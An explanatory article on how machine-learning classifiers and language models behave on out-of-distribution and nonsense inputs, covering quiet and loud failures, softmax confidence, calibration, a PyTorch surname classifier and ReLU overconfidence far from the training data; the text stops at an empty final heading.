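# How trained models behave on inputs unlike their training data: quiet and loud failures

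## What counts as an out-of-distribution input, and when is a failure quiet or loud?

A machine-learning model is a formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input into an output. To train a model, developers run it on a collection of examples (the training data), measure how wrong its outputs are with a score called the loss, and adjust the parameters to lower the loss. A model trained on labeled photographs is a classifier, which picks one label from a fixed list. A language model is trained on text to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word).

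Training data are a sample from some process, such as people photographing their pets and posting the pictures. That process produces some inputs often, others rarely and most conceivable ones never. Statisticians call this pattern of likelihoods a distribution. Most models rely on what *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) calls the closed-world assumption, that the inputs a model receives in use will come from the same distribution as its training data. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input breaks that assumption because the process behind the training data would rarely or never have produced it.

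Training constrains a model's outputs on the training examples and, usually, on similar inputs. It constrains outputs on other inputs very little, because the loss was never computed on them. The model still produces an output for these inputs. An image classifier, for example, takes a grid of numbers and returns a label for any grid of the right size. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a classifier trained only on cats and dogs that receives a picture of an airplane. It may label the airplane confidently if the picture contains a feature that separates cats from dogs. Telling airplanes from animals is not hard, but training did not push the parameters toward it because learning to do so would not have lowered the loss.

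### Four kinds of input

A sharp photograph of a tabby is an ordinary input for the cat-dog classifier. A blurred version is an altered input, because the pixels have changed but "cat" is still the right answer. Researchers call this kind of change covariate shift.

The airplane is a nonsense input, meaning an OOD input for which the task has no right answer. Other examples are a place name typed into a surname classifier and a question about a made-up town. For classifiers, the usual term is semantic shift, which Li and colleagues define as the appearance of new classes, which the model cannot label correctly.

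An unfamiliar input has a right answer, but the model's training did not equip it to give that answer. The clearest cases involve language models. A question about who won yesterday's election has an answer, but no text written before yesterday contains it. Unfamiliar inputs can also look ordinary. A question about an obscure chemist's birthday has the same form as thousands of questions in the training text, so it may not be out-of-distribution in any useful sense, but the model can still lack the answer.

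Yang and colleagues note that researchers normally expect a model to keep answering altered inputs correctly but to make no prediction on new classes. They allow exceptions for high-risk work such as medical imaging, where a cautious system might reject any input that differs from its training data. For most uses, though, an alarm triggered by any such difference would be too broad, because it would go off for the blurred cat, which the model should still classify, as well as for the airplane.

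### Near, far and hard to place

Nonsense inputs also vary in how closely they resemble the training data. *Near OOD* inputs are similar to it in some way, and *far OOD* inputs are plainly different. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a benchmark for methods that detect OOD images, applies this distinction to classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Its near group consists of photographs of other objects, such as bottles and apples. Its far group consists of digits, textures and scenery, which are easier to detect because both their content and their low-level statistics differ from those of the training data. Where to draw the line is a matter of judgment. *OpenOOD v1.5* reports that it was hard or ambiguous to draw by meaning for ImageNet, a larger photograph collection with 1,000 varied categories.

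For a language model trained on much of the web, it is hard even to define "OOD". Almost any long prompt is a sequence of words that never occurred in the training text, and models handle most such prompts well, so new wording cannot be the test. *AP-OOD* (2026), which proposes a detection method, lists further obstacles: developers keep their training data private, the data are so broad that it is hard to find anything outside them, and training in several phases makes it unclear which distribution counts.

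Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, define out-of-distribution (OOD) separately for each stage of training. An input is OOD for a stage if its probability under that stage's data falls below some threshold. For example, a coding request in an odd format might be common enough in the web text of the first stage but absent from the instructions and model answers of the second. If the model fails on that request, it has failed to follow an instruction, and adding knowledge would not help. Applying the definition requires an estimate of each stage's distribution, and outsiders don't have the data to make one for most commercial models.

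Another way around the problem is to train a model on data chosen so that certain inputs are clearly OOD. In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4, which they expected to contain no typing errors, so a misspelled word is OOD for that model by construction. They then put typos into the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, and gave it to full-sized models. With typos in 5% of the words, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 66.7% to 51.0%, and that of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, even though most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's written reasoning contained signs that it had detected the typos. The typos lowered accuracy even though they are probably not OOD in the strict sense for these larger models, since the web is full of misspellings.

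"Nonsense" is an easier label to apply here than "out-of-distribution", because an experimenter who invents a town can be fairly sure that a question about its population has no right answer, whatever the training data contained.

### Logits, softmax and confidence

A classifier's last layer produces one raw score per label, called a logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities, which are positive and add up to 1. It raises *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. Suppose the cat-dog classifier gives a photograph a logit of 2 for cat and 0 for dog. The powers are 7.39 and 1, so the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. The higher probability, 0.88, is the model's confidence in its answer, "cat".

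Softmax depends only on the gap between the logits. Logits of −8 and −10 also give 0.88 and 0.12, so if low scores for both animals did reflect a poor match, softmax would discard that information. The classifier also has no output for "neither". The most uncertain result possible is 0.5 and 0.5, which is also the sensible result for a real animal that looks like it could be either a cat or a dog.

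A language model applies the same function to the logits of every token in its vocabulary. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) measured confidence on multiple-choice questions by rescaling the probabilities of the tokens A, B, C and D to add up to 1. For short answers, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and took the probability of "true" relative to "false". A language model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure", but this figure may differ from the one computed from token probabilities.

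### Calibration and AUROC

Confidence is calibrated if it matches accuracy. Of 100 answers given at 80% confidence, about 80 should be right; if only 60 are, the model is overconfident by 20 points. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Moore, 2026), a preregistered study, found that current language models are overconfident on average. They were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones, so an average can hide errors in both directions. Calibration also depends on the test inputs. A model may be well calibrated on ordinary inputs but not on others. On nonsense inputs, any confidence above zero is too high because no answer is right.

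Good calibration does not by itself provide a warning. A model that gives 70% to every answer and is right 70% of the time has perfect calibration, yet its confidence does nothing to separate the right answers from the wrong ones. The usual measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Take a warning score that ought to be higher for nonsense inputs than for ordinary ones, and try it on three of each. That makes nine pairs. If the nonsense input has the higher score in eight of them, the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. (The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic", a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the alarm threshold moves.)

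Li and colleagues trained a small image network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tried to detect pictures of dogs by how far the network's internal features for each picture lay from those for the training images. The AUROC was 0.537, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. The training task had not required the network to tell cats from dogs, and the features of the two overlapped heavily.

### Quiet or loud, and to whom

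*A Guide to Failure in Machine Learning* (Heim, Wright and Shriver, 2025) classifies failures by cause, as either lack of reliability or lack of robustness. The terms "quiet" and "loud" instead classify them by whether a specified observer could see a warning. A quiet failure is a wrong answer, or any answer to a nonsense input, that comes without such a warning. A loud failure comes with one, which may be an error message, a garbled or impossible output, or low confidence.

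A definition of quiet and loud failures has to specify the observer. *FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in the services that run language models, uses standard monitoring software as the observer. It counts crashes and error codes as loud, and a fault as silent if the service returns the web's standard success code, "200 OK", and passes every health check while failing at its task. The catalogue also notes that silent faults are scarce in bug reports because most services have no way to detect them, so their scarcity is poor evidence that they are rare.

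Three human observers matter for trained models. A user sees only the answer. A developer also sees the model's confidence, and an engineer can read the model's internals, the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to an output. Steyvers and colleagues illustrate the gap between user and developer with a made-up multiple-choice question. The model picks C with a confidence of 0.46, but the right answer is A. The user, who reads only a fluent explanation of why C is correct, puts the chance that C is correct at 0.95. If the developer flags every answer with a confidence below 0.5, the same failure is quiet to the user and loud to the developer. In their experiments with real participants, using GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, people also tended to overestimate the accuracy of answers that came with the models' default explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when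 the extra length did not improve accuracy.

An engineer may be able to detect a failure from a model's internals even when its answer gives no warning. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) maths problems that had no solution, for instance because a key figure was missing. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" in such cases. The weakest did so for 17% of the unanswerable problems and the best for 54%. The researchers also trained probes to tell answerable problems from unanswerable ones. These are simple classifiers that take a model's internal numbers as input. By the end of the working, most of the probes were right more than 80% of the time. Their warnings are usable despite a fair number of errors, but only someone who has access to the internals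 and has built a probe can get them. Suresh and colleagues could not examine the OpenAI models in their study this way because the company's interface does not expose the internals.

Some failures are quiet to all three observers, or nearly so. If the network computes similar features for a dog and a cat, its confidence and internals give little sign of the error. A visible warning can also go unread. If a confidence of 0.46 is recorded in a log file that nobody opens, the failure is by definition loud to the developer, but the warning doesn't help the user.

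### When declining is the right answer

Yang and colleagues give the example of a food classifier, which should reject a selfie instead of labeling it as a dish. Every label would be false, so declining is the only response that does not mislead. Declining a question that does have an answer is a failure, because the user could have been given that answer. It is a loud failure, because the user can see that the model declined and can look elsewhere.

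| Response | Input with a right answer | Nonsense input |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The right answer | Success | Cannot occur |
| Any other answer, no warning | Quiet failure | Quiet failure |
| Any other answer, with a warning | Loud failure | Loud failure |
| Declines | Loud failure | Success |

Unfamiliar inputs belong in the middle column. A model that declines to answer one has failed loudly, although declining is often the best available result because the model would usually be guessing otherwise.

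One of Liu and colleagues' unanswerable problems concerned an appliance sold through a television advertisement. A model assumed a $9.99 handling charge that the problem never mentioned and gave a definite answer. That failure would be quiet to a user who did not check the working against the question. The researchers counted "I don't know" as the correct response to unanswerable problems and also reported accuracy on answerable ones. Both figures are necessary because a model that declined every problem would score perfectly on the unanswerable ones.

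Researchers differ on which inputs count as out-of-distribution. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) hold that knowing when not to answer matters as much as answering correctly, and they test models on questions with false premises, missing details, unknown answers, subjective interpretations and outdated information. Not all of these questions are nonsense. A question whose answer has changed since training ended is unfamiliar, but it still has a right answer, which a model with access to current information could give.

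### "Fail-silent" means something else

Engineers who build dependable computer systems use similar words in nearly the opposite sense. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a silent failure as one in which a system delivers no service at all, such as when a network component stops sending messages. A fail-silent system is one whose failures, to an acceptable extent, are all of this kind. Designers often want that property because a component that stops is easier to work around than one that keeps sending wrong values. When machine-learning researchers write that their systems "fail silently", as the abstract of *Failing Loudly* does, they mean that the systems keep producing wrong values that nothing marks as wrong.

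The older vocabulary's closer match for "loud" and "quiet" is the distinction Avižienis and colleagues make between signaled failures, which the system detects and reports to its user, and unsignaled ones. They call a signal without a failure a false alarm. Engineers would call a classifier fail-silent if it returned nothing whenever its answer would have been wrong, but all its failures would be loud to a user waiting for a label.

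## Why does a model trained on surnames give a plausible answer to a place name?

*NLP From Scratch* (Robertson, 2017), a tutorial for the neural network library PyTorch, trains a classifier that takes a surname and picks one of 18 languages as its origin. The classifier is small enough to follow from input to output. The tutorial uses 17,063 surnames for training and holds back another 3,011 for testing.

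Suppose a user gives the trained network two place names, Wolverhampton in England and Łowicz in Poland, and the random string "xqzjvk". The outputs below are invented for illustration.

| Input | Top label | Second | Third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wolverhampton | English, 0.81 | Scottish, 0.12 | German, 0.03 |
| Łowicz | Polish, 0.55 | Czech, 0.24 | Russian, 0.13 |
| xqzjvk | Czech, 0.38 | Russian, 0.21 | Polish, 0.14 |

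A user who sees only the top label gets no warning in any of the three cases. A developer who flags every prediction with confidence below 0.5 would catch the random string but neither town.

### The network accepts any string

The network first turns each character into a row of 58 numbers. All are zero except for a single 1, which marks the character's place in a list of allowed characters (the upper- and lower-case letters, a space, four punctuation marks and an underscore). It then works through the rows in order, keeping a running summary of 128 numbers called the hidden state. At each character it computes

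hₜ = tanh(W xₜ + U hₜ₋₁ + b)

Here xₜ is the row for the current character and hₜ₋₁ is the hidden state after the previous one. W, U and b are parameters, and tanh squeezes each result into the range from −1 to 1. After the last character, a final layer converts the hidden state into 18 logits, and softmax converts those into probabilities. (The code prints the logarithms of the probabilities. This section converts them back.)

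None of these steps checks that the string is a surname. The formula runs 13 times for "Wolverhampton" and six times for "xqzjvk", and the network outputs 18 probabilities for each string. It would assign a language to every one of the about 2.5 quintillion strings of 13 lower-case letters.

The network would output a language label even without training. When Robertson passes "Albert" through it while its parameters are still random, the top label is Czech, with a probability of 0.062. An even split across the 18 languages would give each one 0.056. Training changes which label ranks first and by how much.

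### Eighteen labels and no way to decline

Just as the cat-dog classifier had no output for "neither", this network has none for "not a surname".

Spreading the probability over several languages would not clearly indicate "none of these", because some real surnames call for that too. The training files list Albert under five languages, so a network that divides its probability among those five is handling the name correctly. A developer could add a nineteenth output for "none of these", but would then have to supply training examples for it.

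### Place names are spelled like surnames

The first two causes would apply equally to Wolverhampton and the random string. Wolverhampton gets a more convincing answer because it is spelled like the training names. Many English surnames come from village names, and "-ton", from an Old English word for a farm or settlement, is a common ending for both.

Some strings are both a surname and a place name. An older version of Robertson's *NLP From Scratch* shows the trained network's output for "Hinton" as Scottish 0.63, English 0.22 and Irish 0.03. Hinton is also the name of several English villages, and because the network receives only the letters, it would give the same numbers for a village as for the surname.

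The Scottish label may result from how that version chose its training examples. It picked a language at random and then a name from that language. mathspp's *your first recurrent neural network*, an adaptation of the tutorial, counts 100 Scottish names and 3,668 English ones in the files. Each Scottish name would therefore have come up about 37 times as often as each English one.

Łowicz ends in "-wicz", like the Polish surname Mickiewicz, but the files contain only 139 Polish names and 9,408 Russian ones. With so few Polish examples, the network could easily confuse Polish with neighboring languages. Partway through training, the older version labeled the Polish surname Gniewek as Czech. The mathspp network was right on only 52% of the surnames held back for testing, so a sensible label for a town is partly luck.

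Experiments on image classifiers suggest that this kind of resemblance is a major cause of quiet failures. In *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021) trained networks on each of five image collections and used the other four as OOD inputs. Scores based on softmax probabilities separated ordinary from OOD images with an average AUROC of 0.884, which is 0.116 short of perfect. They attributed 0.074 of the shortfall to overlap, where the network computes similar features for both kinds of image. They attributed the other 0.042 to OOD images that landed in high-confidence regions beyond the training data and to ordinary images that were ambiguous. This split is an estimate because it depends on how well their statistical model described the features.

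### Training never penalized an answer to a non-name

For each training name, the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the network assigned to the right language. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 2.30 for a probability of 0.1. In Robertson's run, the average loss fell from 0.88 after five passes through the data to 0.43 after 25, so the typical probability for the right language (the geometric mean) rose from about 0.41 to 0.65.

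The training loss is an average over the surnames in the training set, so the answer for Wolverhampton doesn't affect it. Two networks could agree on every one of those surnames while one gives Wolverhampton a 0.99 probability of being English and the other gives each language 1/18. Their losses would be identical, so the training data provide no reason to prefer the more cautious network.

Training still affects the answer indirectly. An adjustment that raises the probability of "English" for surnames ending in "-ton" tends to raise it for other strings with that ending, including town names. The network therefore assigns "English" a higher probability for Wolverhampton as a side effect of learning to classify surnames.

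The training data even include a phrase that isn't a name. "To The First Page" appears many times in the file of Russian surnames and looks like the text of a link on the website that supplied them. Training penalizes the network whenever it fails to classify this phrase as Russian.

### What softmax discards

Even if the logits were low for a string that fits no language well, the probabilities would not show it, since softmax depends only on the gaps between logits. The totals in this example, which uses just three of the languages, show how much it can discard:

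| Logits | *e* to the power of each | Total | Probabilities |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4, 2, 0 | 54.6, 7.39, 1 | 63.0 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |
| −6, −8, −10 | 0.00248, 0.000335, 0.0000454 | 0.00286 | 0.87, 0.12, 0.02 |

The second set is the first with 10 subtracted from every logit. This divides each power, and therefore the total, by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. The factor cancels when softmax divides each power by the total. *Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) treats the powers as the amount of evidence for each class. On that reading, the two inputs have very different total evidence but the same share for each language, and softmax outputs only the shares.

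Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, argue that a language model's probabilities leave out useful information, such as how much training data they rest on. A question that the model met three times in training, with a different answer each time, could produce the same probabilities as one it met 3,000 times with answers of the same three kinds. When they asked Llama 2 to name an American president, the most likely first name got a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been correct. Yet the model gave a very high probability to one hypothesis about the future of the universe, which is an unsolved question.

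The total is less clearly a good measure of evidence in an ordinary classifier. The loss depends only on the probabilities, so adding the same number to every logit does not change it. For a single example, the loss pushes each logit in proportion to the difference between its probability and the target (1 for the right language and 0 for the rest). Those differences sum to zero, so the loss directly changes the gaps between logits but not their average. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a constant shift doesn't affect the loss, but argue that training limits the size of the logits in practice, so that large ones develop only where there is good evidence for them. This is plausible for some networks, but the loss doesn't guarantee it.

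### A sensible answer to a question that does not apply

"English" is a reasonable description of how Wolverhampton is spelled. In a similar, real example from the older tutorial, the network labelled "Satoshi", normally a Japanese first name, as Japanese with a probability of 0.68. The label correctly describes the string, even though the task was to classify surnames.

The network's probabilities are best read as conditional. The illustrative 0.81 for Wolverhampton means roughly that if the string were a surname from the same source as the training names, there would be an 81% chance that it was listed as English. That could be a good estimate, but it doesn't measure how likely the string is to be a surname. A string can be unlikely to be a surname but very likely to be English if it is one.

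Whether a place name is a nonsense input depends on the task. In an exercise at the end of the tutorial, Robertson suggests training the same kind of network to assign any word to a language. For that network, "Wolverhampton" would be a legitimate input and "English" would be the right answer. The probabilities might be much the same as the surname model's.

Suppose a researcher runs the surname classifier over a membership list to estimate how many members have English surnames, but some rows have a town in the surname column. Every row with "Wolverhampton" in that column adds one to the English total. Someone who reads the rows might spot the mistake, but the total would look normal. Random strings would be easier to notice if the classifier labelled them as unlikely languages, so in this case the more plausible labels make the mistake harder to detect.

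### One unknown character

The letter Ł is not among the allowed characters, and different versions of the code handle it differently. The current tutorial replaces any unknown character with an underscore, so the network processes Łowicz as "_owicz". The underscore also replaces ö, é and the hyphen, which all occur in the training names, so its presence doesn't show that an input is unlike the training data. The tutorial defines a function that strips accents and demonstrates it on one name, but the code that loads the training data never calls it.

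The older version replaces an unrecognized character with an apostrophe. It looks up each character with Python's `find` command, which returns −1 if there is no match. Python also accepts −1 as a position, meaning the last item in a list, and the last allowed character is the apostrophe. The network therefore processes "'owicz" without any error or warning. Programmers in the discussion *str.index() and str.find() versus only list.index()* call this behavior a potential source of hard-to-find bugs.

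The mathspp adaptation uses a different command, `index`, which stops the program with an error if there is no match. If a developer passes Łowicz straight to the encoding function, the failure is loud because the program stops before the network produces a label. But the code that takes names from users first deletes any character it cannot convert to a plain letter. It turns Łowicz into "owicz", which the program processes without an error, so the failure is quiet again.

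Even the loud version checks only whether a name's characters are in its alphabet. It would reject the Polish surname Łukasiewicz, which has a right answer, but accept the place name Wolverhampton and the meaningless string "xqzjvk".

### Noise that looks like a digit to a classifier

Researchers had found similar behavior in image classifiers before Robertson wrote the tutorial. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained a small network on handwritten digits and gave it images of random noise. Its average confidence was 91% on Gaussian noise, in which values near the middle are the most common, and 83% on uniform noise, in which all values in a range are equally common. When it misread a real digit, its average confidence was 86%. Hendrycks and Gimpel partly attribute this behavior to the exponential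 in softmax, which turns modest gaps between logits into large differences in probability.

A developer who took the 91% confidence at face value would see no warning. But the network was usually even more confident about real digits. When a real digit was paired with noise, the digit had the higher confidence in 90% of pairs for Gaussian noise and 99% for uniform noise. A developer could therefore detect the failure by comparing each confidence with the usual values for digits, but could miss it by using a cutoff of 50%.

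### Confidence without the object

In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020) used real photographs instead of unnatural inputs like noise, and removed most of each photograph. They blanked out pixels in steps, starting with those whose removal lowered the network's confidence least, and stopped at a small set that still gave the original label with high confidence. For a network trained on ImageNet, an average of 9% of the pixels was enough for 90% confidence.

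The remaining pixels clustered near the image borders, although the object is usually near the center. For a photograph of a pizza, they mostly showed the plate and the table. According to MIT EECS's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, a university news article about the study, the classifier could exceed 90% confidence "using primarily image borders". The method chose different pixels for each image, so a fixed frame cut from any photograph would not necessarily work.

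Carter and colleagues kept 5% of the pixels in the small photographs of CIFAR-10. Their networks classified these reduced images about as accurately as the full ones, and with slightly higher average confidence. Four people who classified a sample of the reduced images got 19% right, where guessing would give 10%.

The pixels do carry information about the class. New networks trained only on the 5% subsets reached nearly the same test accuracy as networks trained on whole images, while those trained on random subsets of the same size reached only about 50%. However, a trained network had chosen the pixels, so their positions may have encoded some of that network's prediction for the full image.

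The labels in this experiment were mostly right, but a classifier that relies on the same patterns could go wrong when they appear without the object. One that needs only a round plate for "pizza" could give that label to a plate of something else, much as a surname model might label a place name "English" because it ends in "-ton". Ordinary accuracy tests would not expose the problem, because their images come from the same source as the training data and contain the same patterns.

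Carter and colleagues used two methods that reduced the effect but did not remove it. Combining several networks made the smallest sufficient sets of pixels larger. Blanking a random fifth of the pixels during both training and use did the same, and also raised accuracy on corrupted images by about six points.

### Did later work change the picture?

An experiment by Pearce and colleagues made the result for noise look less general. They trained a network on digits shrunk to 9 × 9 black-and-white pixels and gave it about 100 million random patterns. The patterns it classified most confidently in each class all had features resembling digits. By analogy, the surname network would probably label a random string ending in "-ov" more confidently than "xqzjvk".

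They also found that networks first trained on ImageNet did much better at separating ordinary from out-of-distribution images, with an average AUROC of 0.995. But the five collections in that test included satellite images, pets and bean leaves, which look very different from one another. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well such networks would detect inputs that closely resemble the training data, as place names resemble surnames.

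The problem remains on harder tests. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers with several scores computed from the logits, including one based on the total that softmax discards. At a threshold that accepted 95% of ordinary images, over 60% of out-of-distribution images also passed on average. The scores did no better than chance on photographs of striped textures.

Li and colleagues' closest parallel to the surname classifier is a model that sorts pairs of sentences by whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. It was right on 96% of ordinary pairs. They then gave it pairs from a different task, each with a question and a sentence that might contain the answer. The alarms based on confidence scores, again set to accept 95% of ordinary pairs, accepted more than 92% of these pairs too.

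## What happens to a model's answers as inputs move further from the training data?

The model labels "Wolverhampton" confidently because the word is spelled like a surname. For inputs that resemble the training data much less, the output depends more on how the model is built. The output may continue the trend at the edge of the training data, return to an average of the training answers, or level off at some other value.

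An input can be far from the training data in two ways. Its numbers may be unusually large, as in an image whose pixel values are ten times the normal maximum. Or its numbers may fall in the normal range but be arranged unlike anything in the training data, as in an image of random noise. Most of the theorems are about inputs with large values, while most of the experiments use inputs with unfamiliar arrangements.

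### The trend continues

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that classifiers built from ReLUs (rectified linear units) become almost certain of some label when nearly any input is scaled up far enough. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant called a bias, then outputs the result if it is positive and zero otherwise.

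Some units output zero for a given input and others do not. As long as that pattern stays the same, the whole network reduces to multiplications and additions, and its logits are

f(x) = Vx + a

Here x is the input, V is a table of weights with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. A function of this form is called affine. A different pattern of zeros gives a different V and a, so the patterns divide the possible inputs into regions, each with its own affine function. The number of regions is finite because the number of units is finite.

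Now multiply an input x by a growing number α. The point αx moves away from zero in a straight line. Each region is convex, which means that it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points, so the line cannot leave a region and come back to it later. Since there are only finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, a single affine function gives all the logits, and the gap between the logits of classes k and l is

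α(vₖ − vₗ)·x + (aₖ − aₗ)

where vₖ is the row of V for class k. The second part is fixed, but the first grows in proportion to α. One class pulls ahead of all the others by an ever larger gap, and softmax converts that gap into a confidence approaching 100%. The theorem holds for "almost any" input because two classes can tie, but only in rare directions or if two rows of V are identical.

Take a network with two classes, and suppose that the gap in its last region is 0.5 times α:

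| α | Logit gap | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.993 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.99995 |

The input's numbers have become larger, but the input is no more like the winning class. Temperature scaling, a common calibration method that divides every logit by the same constant, only delays the effect. With a constant of 2, the gap reaches 10 at α = 40 instead of α = 20.

Hein and colleagues checked the theorem on networks trained on four collections of small images. They multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the network trained on handwritten digits, 8.1 for CIFAR-10 and 28.1 for house numbers. Even networks they had trained to give low confidence on noise reached 99.9%, usually at a larger factor.

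Pixel values have a maximum, so the scaled images were not valid images and the theorem does not strictly apply to photographs. But when the researchers cut the scaled noise back to the valid range, the ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence at least 98.7% of the time. Other kinds of data, such as incomes or distances, may have no maximum. The theorem does not cover the surname classifier, because its tanh function is not made of affine pieces and its inputs are rows of zeros and ones, which cannot be scaled up.

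This behavior depends on the network's design. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial-basis networks, which compute each logit as a weighted sum of bumps centered on the training examples. A bump's height at distance d is *e*^(−γd²), where γ sets its width. With γ = 1, the height is 0.37 at a distance of 1 and 0.0001 at a distance of 3. All the logits are therefore close to zero far from every training example, and softmax gives each class nearly the same probability. With ten classes, the confidence falls to about 10%, which is a clear warning to a developer.

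Treating a ReLU network's weights as uncertain also reduces overconfidence. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (2020) proved that doing this for the last layer alone can keep confidence below 100% far from the training data. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020) points out that these networks can still be overconfident, though less than ordinary ones.

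The same geometry affects regression models, which predict a quantity, such as a price, instead of a class. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proved that the predictions of very wide two-layer ReLU networks quickly become linear outside the training range, along any direction away from zero. These networks can therefore extend a straight-line relationship correctly, but not most curves.

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of networks trained on x² for x between −3 and 3. The slope of x² at 3 is 6, so a ReLU network predicts roughly 6x − 9 beyond that point. At x = 4 this formula gives 15, close to the true value of 16. At x = 6 it gives 27 instead of 36, and at x = 200 it gives 1,191 instead of 40,000.

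Many transformers, the type of network behind most language models, replace the ReLU with a smoother function called GELU. A single GELU unit grows without limit in one direction and fades to zero in the other. Rocha and colleagues found that 14 of 15 GELU networks trained on x² diverged on both sides of the data because some of their units grew in one direction and some in the other.

### The answer reverts to an average

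For inputs that are strange but not large, researchers have found something close to the opposite of growing confidence. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, observed that networks' outputs tended to move toward a constant as images and texts became less like the training data. The constant was often close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that would minimize the training loss if the model had to ignore its input. In symbols, it is the value of c that minimizes

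(1/N) Σ L(c, yᵢ)

where y₁ to y_N are the right answers for the N training examples and L is the loss on one example.

The optimal constant solution depends on the type of output. For a classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data. A classifier trained equally often on each of the 20,074 names in the surname files would have a constant of about 47% Russian, 18% English and less than 1% Polish. For a regression model trained to minimize squared error, the constant is the average training answer. Some regression models also output a spread, and their constant is the average answer with the spread of all the training answers.

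Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions of the same tasks, including noisy and blurred photographs, sketches of objects, skin images from other countries and product reviews by other customers. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a separate model to distinguish its inputs from the training inputs. The more easily this model could distinguish them, the closer the original network's outputs generally were to the optimal constant solution (the single output that would minimize average training loss if the network ignored its input). The trend appeared with three loss functions and with both convolutional networks (a common design for images) and transformers.

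The evidence for text is thin. The product reviews were the only text dataset, and the researchers enlarged the shift by keeping only misclassified reviews. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, so this choice alone could have brought the outputs closer to the constant.

All of these test inputs still had right answers. Hein and colleagues measured confidence on inputs that had none. Their digit network had an average confidence of 0.99 on real digits, 0.82 on handwritten letters, 0.65 on pictures of clothing, 0.49 on gray photographs of animals and vehicles, and 0.46 on smoothed noise. Confidence fell toward the optimal constant solution's value of about 0.1 but stayed well above it. It separated digits from the noise almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.998) but separated them less well from the letters (0.883). The CIFAR-10 network fits the pattern less well, because its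 average confidence was 0.83 on noise but only 0.76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, a similar collection with different classes.

### Shrinking features and constant biases

Kang and colleagues attribute reversion to how a model's layers process unusual inputs. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights and adds its biases, which are the same for every input. After training, the weights respond strongly to only a few patterns in those numbers. Training inputs produce these patterns, but unusual inputs often do not.

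Suppose part of a layer computes 2h₁ + 0.1h₂ + 1, where h₁ and h₂ are features and 1 is the bias. A training input with h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0 gives 7, of which the bias contributes only 1. An unusual input with the two values swapped gives 1.3, most of which is the bias. The signal weakens further with each layer until the biases largely determine the output.

The researchers also calculated what the network would output if the signal at a late layer were zero. In their digit and CIFAR-10 networks, the result was close to the optimal constant solution. They partly explain this match using a simplified two-class network, in which training sets the final bias according to the labels of the examples nearest the class boundary. If those labels occur in the same proportions as in the whole training set, the bias approximates the optimal constant solution.

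In regression models that output a spread, the predicted spread grew as the inputs became stranger. This is evidence against the simpler theory that all outputs shrink toward zero, which would also explain a classifier's even probabilities. *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) provides independent evidence that features shrink. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, the features of house-number images lay closer to zero than those of ordinary images.

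Reversion can fail when an unusual input contains a pattern that the weights respond to. Kang and colleagues made small adversarial changes to images of digits, chosen to increase the network's loss. The features the network computed from these images grew instead of shrinking, and its outputs moved away from the constant. Hein and colleagues made similar changes to images of noise, altering each pixel by at most 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Average confidence rose to 100% in all four of their ordinary networks, although the images still looked like noise.

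A model's outputs can also move away from the constant without an attacker. When Kang and colleagues blurred photographs of faces, a network's age estimates reverted toward the constant. When they added impulse noise, which sets scattered pixels to extreme values, the estimates rose away from it. They suspect that the network had learned to use uneven texture as a sign of wrinkles, but they are not sure why blur and noise had different effects.

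### The answer levels off

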